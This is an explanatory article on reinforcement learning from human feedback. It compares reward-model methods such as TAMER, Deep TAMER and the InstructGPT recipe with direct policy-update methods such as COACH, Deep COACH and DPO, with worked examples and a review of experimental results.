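# Learned reward models and direct policy updates from human feedback: stability, normalisation and warm-up costs

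## How human judgements can train a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods that train an artificial agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. The agent may be a simulated robot, a program that plays video games or a language model that writes answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that scores behaviour, and the agent learns by trial and error to score well. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that formula, but people can often still tell good behaviour from bad. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what such a formula would look like for a household robot or for a car in a busy city. They also list cases where a plausible formula went wrong, such as agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

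Engineers can use human judgements to train an agent in two ways. They can train a separate network to predict the judgements and then train the agent on those predictions, or they can update the agent directly from the judgements. The choice affects how stable training is, whether they have to rescale the reward, and how many judgements people must give before the agent improves.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

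*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the situation the agent observes, here the room temperature. The action is what the agent does next, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is a number that follows the action, 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, and in modern systems it is a neural network. At first the thermostat switches the heater at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more probable, until the heater comes on in a cold room and goes off in a warm one.

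Immediate reward is a poor guide to action. In a room at 60°F, turning the heater on earns nothing until the room has warmed up. Algorithms therefore aim at the return, the sum of all the rewards from now on:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead adds 0.81.

The value of a state is the average return that the current policy earns from there. The advantage of an action is the average return after taking that action, minus the value of the state. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the gain over the average action in that state. Suppose that in a room at 65°F the policy turns the heater on half the time, and that the return averages 8 after "on" and 4 after "off". The state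 has a value of 6, so "on" has an advantage of +2 and "off" of −2. If the policy instead turns the heater on 90% of the time, and for simplicity the two returns stay at 8 and 4, the value rises to 7.6 and the advantage of "on" drops to 0.4. The advantage shrinks because "on" is less of an improvement on a policy that already chooses it most of the time. An action's advantage therefore depends on the policy, which matters for interpreting a trainer's praise.

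The algorithm has to estimate these averages. Actor–critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and use its estimates to decide which actions the policy (the "actor") should take more often. The critic is separate from the reward model, which in the methods below supplies the rewards that the critic predicts.

Algorithms also differ in which experience they learn from. An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, learns only from what the current policy has just done. An off-policy algorithm, such as SAC, can also learn from older behaviour stored in a replay buffer. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which on-policy training tends to be more stable but off-policy training learns more from each piece of experience.

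### What people judge

Kaufmann and colleagues explain that replacing the reward formula with a person who types a reward after every action rarely works, because it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for the person, and people do not give consistent numbers. Researchers therefore ask people for feedback that is easier to give.

One easier way to train an agent is to give evaluative feedback, a "good" or "bad" signal about what it has just done. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a trainer watching the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* approves when the character jumps over a skull and disapproves when it runs into one. The trainer need not be able to play the game well. It is harder to decide what the signal measures. Some methods treat it as the reward for that one step, others as a forecast of how well the agent will do from there, and others as an advantage, which is how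 much better the action was than the agent's usual behaviour. The last reading fits a trainer who praises an improvement warmly and stops once the agent makes the better move routinely. Silence is ambiguous too. In a 2015 experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, trainers told that silence counted as approval used it differently from trainers told the opposite, and the agent had to interpret silence accordingly to learn well.

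The other common form is the comparison, in which a person sees two clips of behaviour, or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. Each item serves as the standard for the other, whereas a trainer who calls a single item "good" is applying an unstated standard, which may well be the agent's usual performance. Kaufmann and colleagues judge comparisons easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but they note that each choice carries little information and that the two items have to be similar enough to compare. The volume of feedback can still be small. In their 2017 experiments with video games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one or two seconds and needed feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions.

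People can also rank longer lists, correct the agent's behaviour or comment in ordinary language, but most work on learned reward models and direct policy updates uses evaluative feedback or comparisons.

### From choices to numbers

A comparison yields a choice, and reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a reward r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring item i to item j is the logistic function, σ, of the difference:

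P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

If items i and j have equal rewards, the chance that a person chooses i is 50%. If i's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. For a clip, r is the sum of the rewards over its steps. Learning from human choices means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula.

The assumption is strong because it implies that everything people might care about fits on a single scale and that disagreement between judges is noise around it. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

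Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same 73% preference as rewards of 102 and 101. With language models, people compare answers to the same prompt. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that one can therefore add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any of the predicted preferences.

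### The two routes

With these pieces in hand, the two routes are short to state:

- human judgements → reward model → policy
- human judgements → policy

A reward model is a separate network, trained on human judgements, that scores behaviour. Once trained, it can score behaviour that no person has looked at, so a modest number of judgements can support a great deal of trial and error. Kaufmann and colleagues add that engineers can test the reward model by itself before any policy depends on it.

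A direct policy update computes the change to the policy from the judgements, without a reward model. There are two families of direct methods, which have developed almost separately. In the first, a trainer watches the agent and gives evaluative feedback as it acts, and the algorithm adjusts the policy immediately. COACH is the best-known example. In the second, the algorithm uses stored comparisons to make the chosen answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. The standard example is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for language models. Neither family uses a reward model, but they have little else in common, so a result about COACH is weak evidence about DPO.

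A method that uses live feedback can still rely on a separate reward model instead of updating the policy directly. TAMER, an early system for live trainers, fits one to predict the trainer's signals and picks the action with the highest prediction.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Lambert lists some adjustments needed to apply the vocabulary above to language models. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The complete answer receives a single reward, usually without discounting. Unlike a thermostat or a game-playing agent, which typically starts from random behaviour, the policy starts out as a capable model, so training can make it worse as well as better.

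To limit the damage, engineers subtract a charge for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy. The training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the strength of this KL penalty. The reference policy is usually a model that engineers have already fine-tuned on good example answers, and, as *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) spells out, the policy in training begins as an exact copy of it.

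The penalty preserves what the model has already learned, keeps its answers varied, and discourages it from exploiting mistakes in the reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives an exact formula for the policy that maximises the objective: the probability of each answer is its probability under the reference policy, multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

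If a prompt has only two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and practically always with β = 0.1. These probabilities are the logistic function of the reward difference divided by β. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same function, and DPO is built on that match. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β.

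### Two distinctions that cut across the routes

People often confuse the contrast between the two routes with two other contrasts. One is between offline data collection, where people judge a fixed set of behaviour, and online collection, where they judge new behaviour from the current policy as training goes on. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines an offline and an online version of the same reward-model procedure. In the online version, each round's policy generates the answers that people judge next, but the KL penalty is still measured against the original reference policy, not the previous round's policy.

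Direct updates can also be online or offline. Live feedback is online by nature. DPO usually runs on a fixed collection, but an engineer can gather fresh comparisons and run it again. Tülu 3, an open recipe for language models from 2024 that Lambert helped to write, falls between the two. It applied a direct method to comparisons that included answers from the model in training, and used language models as the judges.

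| | Offline: a fixed set of judgements | Online: new judgements during training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Fit the reward model once, then train the policy on its scores | Alternate between collecting judgements, refitting the reward model and training the policy |
| Direct update | Run DPO on stored comparisons | Run COACH with a live trainer, or DPO on fresh comparisons |

An online method can still be off-policy. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues give a generic algorithm that collects new judgements in every round but trains its policy on data from a replay buffer.

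Methods also differ in whether they use reinforcement learning or a supervised loss. A supervised loss measures how far a network's output is from a target already in the data. Reinforcement learning samples behaviour from the policy and makes the behaviour that scores well more probable. The direct route is not always supervised, and the reward-model route does not always use reinforcement learning. COACH, for example, is a reinforcement-learning method with no reward model. Rejection sampling has a reward model but can do without reinforcement learning. The policy generates a batch of answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30 according to Lambert, the reward model selects the best, and the policy is then trained on those with ordinary supervised learning.

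### Three costs of a reward model

Researchers usually cite three drawbacks of learned reward models. First, if the reward model keeps learning from new judgements during policy training, the reward is non-stationary, so the same behaviour can receive different scores at different times. Second, comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the learned reward has no natural zero, and its scale can vary between trained networks. Third, the reward model needs a warm-up period of human judgements and computing time before its scores are good enough to train the policy.

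## Training a separate reward model from human judgements

The simplest learned reward model predicts how a trainer will react to an action. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) around such a model.

### TAMER

In TAMER, a trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The algorithm treats each keypress as a number, h, and uses ordinary regression to fit a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts h from the state s and the action a. After each signal, it computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer pressed the approval key, which counts as 1, the error is 0.8, and the prediction rises for that action and for similar ones. If the trainer presses nothing,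 the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.

The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback. TAMER uses this rule as its policy instead of a policy network. Knox and Stone found that the rule explores enough for many tasks. If a trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the action's predicted feedback eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead. The rule works less well when the trainer does not know that a better action exists.

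In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds, so it has moved on by the time the trainer presses a key. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent actions, in proportion to the chance that the trainer was responding to each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a keypress arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, too recently for the trainer to have reacted to it. The action before it gets 25%, because a quarter of the 0.2-to-0.6-second window falls within it, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

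Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. By the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines a game, while a published reinforcement-learning agent had cleared 5 at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other published methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the TAMER agents, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred. The advantage was smaller in Mountain Car, where nineteen people trained agents. The TAMER agents led for about five attempts before a well-tuned reinforcement-learning agent caught up.

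### Why TAMER looks only one step ahead

TAMER maximises only the next piece of predicted feedback, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the return. This amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Knox and Stone justify this by saying that the trainer has already thought about the future. Someone training the thermostat, for example, would approve as soon as it turned the heater on in a cold room, without waiting for the room to warm up. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human feedback as rich in information but flawed. It says programmed reward carries little information but is flawless, since it defines good behaviour.

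Adding up human feedback over time can make the agent worse. People tend to give more approval than disapproval, even to agents that perform badly. If an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum can walk in a circle and collect slightly more approval than disapproval on each lap, it will circle forever, because reaching the goal ends the feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits". Discounting does not necessarily remove the incentive to circle. At γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50, which may exceed anything the trainer gives for reaching the goal.

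Knox and Stone took the reward models of nineteen Mountain Car trainers and ran reinforcement learning on each at a range of discount factors. All nineteen models produced the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and eighteen did at γ = 0.99. Those trainers had been teaching a short-sighted agent, so their feedback may have been suited to low discount factors. To rule this out, a second experiment had people train agents in a small grid world with the discount factor already set. Performance again fell as γ rose, and 87% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit.

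The trouble comes from combining generous feedback with a task that ends at the goal. When Knox and Stone changed the grid world so that reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start and feedback continued, agents learned well even at γ = 0.99. Knox and Stone also point out that the short-sighted approach requires the trainer to teach the right action in each situation, because the model never learns what the goal is. If someone blocks the usual path, an agent that has learned the goal can look for another route, while TAMER's agent needs more training.

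### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER used a linear model, which needs a small set of informative features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network so that a person could train an agent that sees only the pixels of an Atari game. They tested it on *Bowling*.

A large network normally needs more data than one person can provide in a sitting, so Warnell and colleagues did much of the training without human feedback. They first trained an encoder on game screens from random play in a simulator. It compressed two screens, 51,200 pixel values in all, into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild the screens. They then froze the encoder and used the trainer's feedback to fit only a small network on top of it, which predicts the feedback for each of the four possible actions.

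They also changed the regression. For each recent action, the loss is

w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where w is the assumed probability that the trainer was responding to that action. In the original TAMER, the weighted average of the predictions for all the recent actions has to match the signal. In Deep TAMER, each action's own prediction has to match it, and w sets how much a mismatch counts. The window also had to be longer, reaching back four seconds, because trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell.

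Deep TAMER stores every feedback signal in a replay buffer and reuses it. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 time steps, and the algorithm updated from the buffer every 10. In 100 steps it therefore made about 4 updates from new feedback and 10 from stored feedback.

Nine trainers each practised for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up bowling better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same screen images, and neither did two standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms in the same time. Earlier published attempts had failed even with 50 to 100 million steps of practice. These results probably overstate how well the method works in general, because Warnell and colleagues tested only *Bowling*, where the player makes few decisions per ball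 and anyone can see whether a throw went well.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Many tasks need far more practice than a trainer could sit through. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, designed a system in which people judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour and a reward model scores the rest. The system has two networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes at the same time:

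1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to increase the sum of the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward can change while the policy is learning. Christiano and colleagues chose reinforcement-learning algorithms they expected to cope with a changing reward. Unlike TAMER, their method trains the policy to take future rewards into account. The reward model therefore only has to identify good moments, and reinforcement learning finds the actions that lead to them.

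The person can choose either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted rewards of the two clips give a probability P₁ that the person prefers clip 1 and P₂ = 1 − P₁ that they prefer clip 2. The reward model minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

−(μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂)

Here μ₁ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2 and ½ if they called it a tie, and μ₂ is 1 − μ₁. Suppose the model gives clip 1 a total reward 2 higher than clip 2, so that P₁ is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person chose clip 1 and 2.13 if they chose clip 2. In the second case, training reduces the difference between the two rewards. It also does so after a tie, because the loss is then lowest when P₁ is 0.5.

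People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. Under the plain formula, if the rewards differ by 10, a single slip produces a loss of 10, and training may distort the model's rewards to fit the mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability to 0.9 × P₁ + 0.05. This keeps the probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on any single answer is at most about 3.

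The system trains several reward models, usually three, instead of one. Each learns from its own random sample of the comparisons, and the reward is the average of their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the system draws about ten times as many as it needs and sends the ones on which the models disagree most. This is a rough way to find informative comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

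### What the 2017 experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the system on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task has a programmed reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. They also removed the usual restart when a robot falls over, because the agent could learn something about the goal from it. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. For reference, the researchers also ran the system with synthetic judgements from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

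On the robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons, which take a person less than an hour to make, nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons the system did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward function also rewarded the steps that lead up to success. Human judgements ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to just as efficient. They were clearly better on the task with Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because people were asked to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

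Average performance with the learned reward was comparable to that with the true reward, but training was less stable and results varied more. This finding rests mainly on the synthetic judgements, for which each robot curve averages five runs. Each human-feedback curve shows a single run, so the experiments don't show how much variation human judges add. One of the researchers also gave the human feedback on two of the robot tasks.

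The Atari games were harder. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the agents improved substantially on most games but did not always match agents trained on the true reward. With synthetic judgements, agents came close to that level on *BeamRider* and *Pong* after 3,300 comparisons but never reached it on *Space Invaders* or *Breakout*. With human judgements, the agent failed to get past the first level of *Q\*bert*, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, agents trained on human judgements did better than those trained on the true reward. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

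The system could also learn behaviour that nobody had a reward formula for. The researchers used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright.

### The language-model version

By 2022 the same idea had become a three-stage recipe for training language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the recipe was applied to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which presents open software for this kind of training, calls the three stages the classic approach.

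In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the model began to overfit after one pass through these examples, but more passes improved the ratings people gave it.

In the second stage, engineers build the reward model from the fine-tuned language model. They remove its last layer, which outputs next-word probabilities, and train the network to produce a single number for a prompt and answer. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the same cross-entropy as before but without ties. The reward model retains the language model's ability to process text, so it only has to learn from the comparisons which answers people prefer.

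The third stage is reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor–critic algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The reward model scores each complete answer, and engineers subtract the KL penalty at each token (a word or part of a word). If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference policy gives it 0.3, the penalty is β × log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69β. If the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference policy does, the penalty is negative and slightly raises the reward. The total penalty per answer, averaged over the answers that the policy writes, is β times the KL divergence. *OpenRLHF* notes that engineers can start the critic from the reward model's weights, which makes the beginning of PPO training more stable.

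In this basic form, the reward model stays fixed during the third stage, but the policy can drift towards answers unlike any that people compared, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The KL penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which the predicted reward rises while the answers get worse.

### The argument for a separate model

The usual case for a reward model is that it saves human labour, and it rests on three premises.

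Human time is scarce compared with the practice an agent needs. According to the appendix of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, at 15 steps per second of play. Watching all of it would take a person more than 900 hours. The 5,500 comparisons covered at most 275,000 steps, about 0.5% of the run, and took roughly five hours. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered it infeasible to train an Atari agent with methods that learn only while a trainer is giving feedback.

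The second premise is that the agent's own experience is cheap to collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing for one Atari run cost about $25, against about $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage. At those 2017 prices, even free labels would have cut the total cost by little more than half. The premise holds for games and simulators, and for language models, which can generate many answers quickly. It is weaker for physical robots, which practise in real time and can break. Warnell and colleagues make this objection to Christiano and colleagues' system, which needed around 10 million simulator steps while people were giving feedback.

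The third is that the fitted model generalises, so that its scores are roughly right for behaviour that nobody has judged. The results on robots and Atari games support this, though only for a model that kept receiving new comparisons. Performance was poor when all the comparisons came from the start of training. A policy network trained directly on feedback also generalises to new situations, but a reward model provides a score for new behaviour, so trial and error can continue when nobody is there to judge it.

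A reward model saves human labour by scoring practice that the trainer doesn't watch, so it offers no such saving when a task needs little experience. A *Bowling* agent learns in 15 minutes, and the trainer can watch all of them. Any advantage that Deep TAMER gets from its reward model must therefore have another source, such as the ease of fitting the model by regression to stored feedback.

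## Updating the policy directly from live feedback

If a trainer is already watching every move, an algorithm can use the trainer's judgements to update the policy immediately, without fitting a reward model. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to do this.

COACH is based on MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that a trainer's feedback estimates an action's advantage, so that "good" means "better than what you usually do". In an actor–critic algorithm, the critic's error after each action measures how much better or worse things went than expected, and on average this error equals the advantage. If the argument is right, the trainer can therefore replace the critic.

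TAMER is based on a different assumption, that a good move deserves the same signal every time. To see the difference, suppose that three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and earns praise. Its advantage falls to about −1, and it earns criticism, once the agent nearly always takes the best action. Praise for the best action also fades as the agent adopts it, just as the advantage of "on" shrank in the thermostat example. MacGlashan and colleagues note that professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in this way.

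### The virtual dog experiment

Earlier experiments had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but the trainers might have been tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether trainers would praise or criticise the same action depending on what the agent had done before.

In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were asked to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider from −50 (punishment) through 0 (doing nothing) to 50 (praise). The dog followed a script regardless of the feedback. In its first two walks it was "bad" (straight through the green), "alright" (around the green by a longer route) or "good" (around the green by the shortest route), depending on the trainer's group. In the third walk every dog was "alright", so all the trainers judged the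 same first step.

| Dog's first two walks | Mean feedback on the first step of the third walk | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog has improved | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright, so the dog is unchanged | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so the dog has got worse | −10.8 | −18 |

The improved dog received significantly better feedback than the other two. This is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, although the paper does not report the number of participants, and the trainers heard in advance how good their dog was.

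The evidence that feedback equals the advantage is weaker. Trainers criticised a dog whose behaviour had not changed at least as harshly as one that had got worse. If feedback equalled the advantage, the unchanged dog would have received neutral feedback, because its steps have an advantage of zero, and the dog that had got worse would have received the harshest. Trainers seem to have compared the dog partly with its own past behaviour and partly with the route they wanted it to take.

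Policy shaping treats feedback as a label that marks an action as right or wrong. In 2013, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, put the probability that an action is right at

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the chance that any one label is correct and Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If C is 0.8, two "right" labels make the probability 94%. The agent multiplies its estimates by the probabilities from a policy that it learns from a programmed reward, so the method supplements a reward formula instead of replacing it. In small versions of *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, with perfect labels after every action, it beat three other ways of adding feedback to a reward. With 80% accurate labels on half the actions, it came first only in *Frogger*. A program supplied all the labels. The method also has no way to represent a trainer who praises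 a mediocre move as progress and later criticises it, because the two labels cancel out.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts these methods by what the feedback acts on. TAMER uses feedback in place of the reward, policy shaping applies it to the policy, and COACH applies it to the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's weights.

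### The COACH update

After each piece of feedback, COACH changes the policy's weights θ by

α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size, f is the feedback and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The last term is the direction that raises the log of that probability fastest. Positive feedback moves the weights in that direction and negative feedback moves them the opposite way. If the trainer is silent, f is 0 and nothing changes.

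Take a policy that chooses between actions A and B and keeps a score for each. The probability of A is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. If the trainer approves of A, the update raises A's score by α × (1 − the probability of A) and lowers B's by the same amount. Suppose that both scores start at 0 and that α is 1:

1. A has a probability of 0.50. One "good" moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, a difference of 1, and A's probability rises to 0.73.
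2. A second "good" moves each score by only 0.27. The difference becomes 1.54, and A's probability rises to 0.82.

A third "good" would raise the probability of A from 0.82 to 0.87. Feedback on an unusual action has much more effect. If the agent takes B instead and the trainer approves, the probability of B rises from 0.18 to 0.53. If the agent takes A and the trainer disapproves, the probability of A falls only from 0.82 to 0.77. Once A has reached 0.99, a "bad" barely changes it, so negative feedback alone is slow to change a strong preference.

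If the feedback equals the advantage on average, this is an ordinary policy-gradient method, and MacGlashan and colleagues can use the standard proof that it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The proof also holds if the feedback is the action's average return minus any amount that does not depend on the action. No trainer can supply such numbers exactly, because that would require knowing the policy's probabilities, which a trainer can only guess by watching.

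For real-time use, the algorithm also has to work out which action the trainer meant. It assumes a fixed reaction time, 0.2 seconds in the robot experiment, and keeps an eligibility trace, a fading sum of recent gradients:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a | s)

Feedback then changes the policy's weights by α × f × e, so it also affects earlier actions, but its effect shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back in time. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. For ordinary feedback of +1 or −1, λ was 0.95, so the effect halved about every half second. The trainer could also give a special +4 with λ at 0.9999, which rewarded a whole sequence of behaviour because the effect took nearly four minutes to halve.

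### COACH and TAMER compared

MacGlashan and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to perform five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer taught in parts. In one of those, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder and rewarded the whole sequence.

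TAMER also tended to forget. The trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still in front of the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it drove forward. TAMER learns to predict feedback, and the single reward was well below the prediction built up by the earlier burst, so it lowered the prediction for staying still until driving forward scored higher. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the action it follows more likely. This difference between predicting feedback and updating a policy is real, but the robot results are only qualitative, and the only trainer was one of the paper's authors.

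MacGlashan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in a simulated 8 × 5 grid, where they ran three algorithms 99 times with each of three kinds of computer-generated feedback. The third algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run return of each action.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal, penalty for bad squares | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor with no trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
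| Praise for every correct action | Did poorly, because it avoided ending the run | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantage under the current policy | 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | 29% of runs never reached the goal in 100 attempts | Best |

Each algorithm performed best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH performed best with the other kinds, as long as it used an eligibility trace when rewards came late. The simulation cannot show which kind of feedback people give, so the case for COACH over TAMER still depends on the dog experiment.

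### Deep COACH

The robot used a linear policy and hand-built image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) replaced these with a neural network that learns from pixels. They added four things to COACH so that the network could learn from a few dozen feedback signals.

Deep COACH cuts the agent's experience into windows of up to 10 steps, each ending with an action that the trainer judged. It computes a separate trace for each window with λ at 0.35, so the last action gets full weight, the one before it 35% and the one before that 12%.

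Like Deep TAMER, the algorithm stores feedback in a replay buffer and reuses it. At each step, it updates the policy on 16 windows drawn at random from the buffer. The policy has changed since the agent took those actions, so the algorithm multiplies each gradient by an importance weight, which is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If that probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.50, the weight is 2.

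As in Deep TAMER, the feedback adjusts only a few small layers, in this case two, on top of a frozen, pretrained encoder. Arumugam and colleagues trained their encoder on 10,000 images.

**Entropy regularisation.** Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Deep COACH adds a large entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 1.5, to keep the probabilities close together. The agent always takes its most probable action, because random choices would make its behaviour hard to judge. If the three actions have probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, a small update can change which one comes first, and the trainer sees the effect at once. Always taking the top action breaks the importance weights' assumption that the agent samples its actions, but Arumugam and colleagues accepted this because it made training easier for people.

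The replay buffer also fits poorly with the idea behind COACH, which is that praise means an action was better than what the agent usually does. Praise given ten minutes ago was relative to the agent's policy at that time, and the policy has since changed. Importance weights correct for how often the policy now takes the action, but they don't update the feedback itself. A mediocre action that earned praise early on stays in the buffer as a good one, even if the trainer would now criticise it. Deep COACH can therefore learn from out-of-date judgements even though it has no reward model.

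### The Minecraft comparison

Arumugam and colleagues compared Deep COACH with Deep TAMER and with the original linear COACH, which used the same encoder. They tested them on two tasks in a small room in *Minecraft*, slowing the game to a fifth of its normal speed so that trainers had time to react. The agent had to walk to a gold block in the first task and keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room in the second. Two of the paper's authors acted as trainers and ran five trials of the first task and three of the second. Deep COACH learned each task from fewer than 100 feedback signals in 10 to 15 minutes.

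On the first task, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached the block reliably after a few attempts, although Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour changed. Linear COACH did not generalise, and it sometimes got stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback. This may be because, as in the worked example above, criticism has almost no effect on an action whose probability is close to 1. Arumugam and colleagues suspect that the problem came from mapping so many inputs directly to so few actions.

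On the second task, Deep COACH patrolled the room steadily. Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes got stuck turning left and right, apparently because it spread each feedback signal over recent actions and successive signals overlapped. Both agents forgot some of what they had learned. Deep COACH occasionally cut across the middle of the room but nearly always recovered after a few updates, while in some trials Deep TAMER never recovered.

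Such a small study shows very little about which method is better. The two trainers knew how both algorithms worked and had written one of them. They chose the settings by what they call prolonged but informal tuning, and Deep TAMER used the learning rate chosen for Deep COACH. On the task with more trials, the two methods performed about equally well by the end. Arumugam and colleagues say they wanted to show what the approach could do, not that most users would succeed with it, and they left a proper study with non-expert trainers to future work. The results do show that a person can train a small network from pixels without a reward model, at least in a simple room with three actions.

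### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback is that someone has to be present throughout training, which is practical for a 15-minute task but not for one that needs millions of steps. Deep COACH's replay buffer only partly helps, because it reuses old judgements and provides none about new behaviour.

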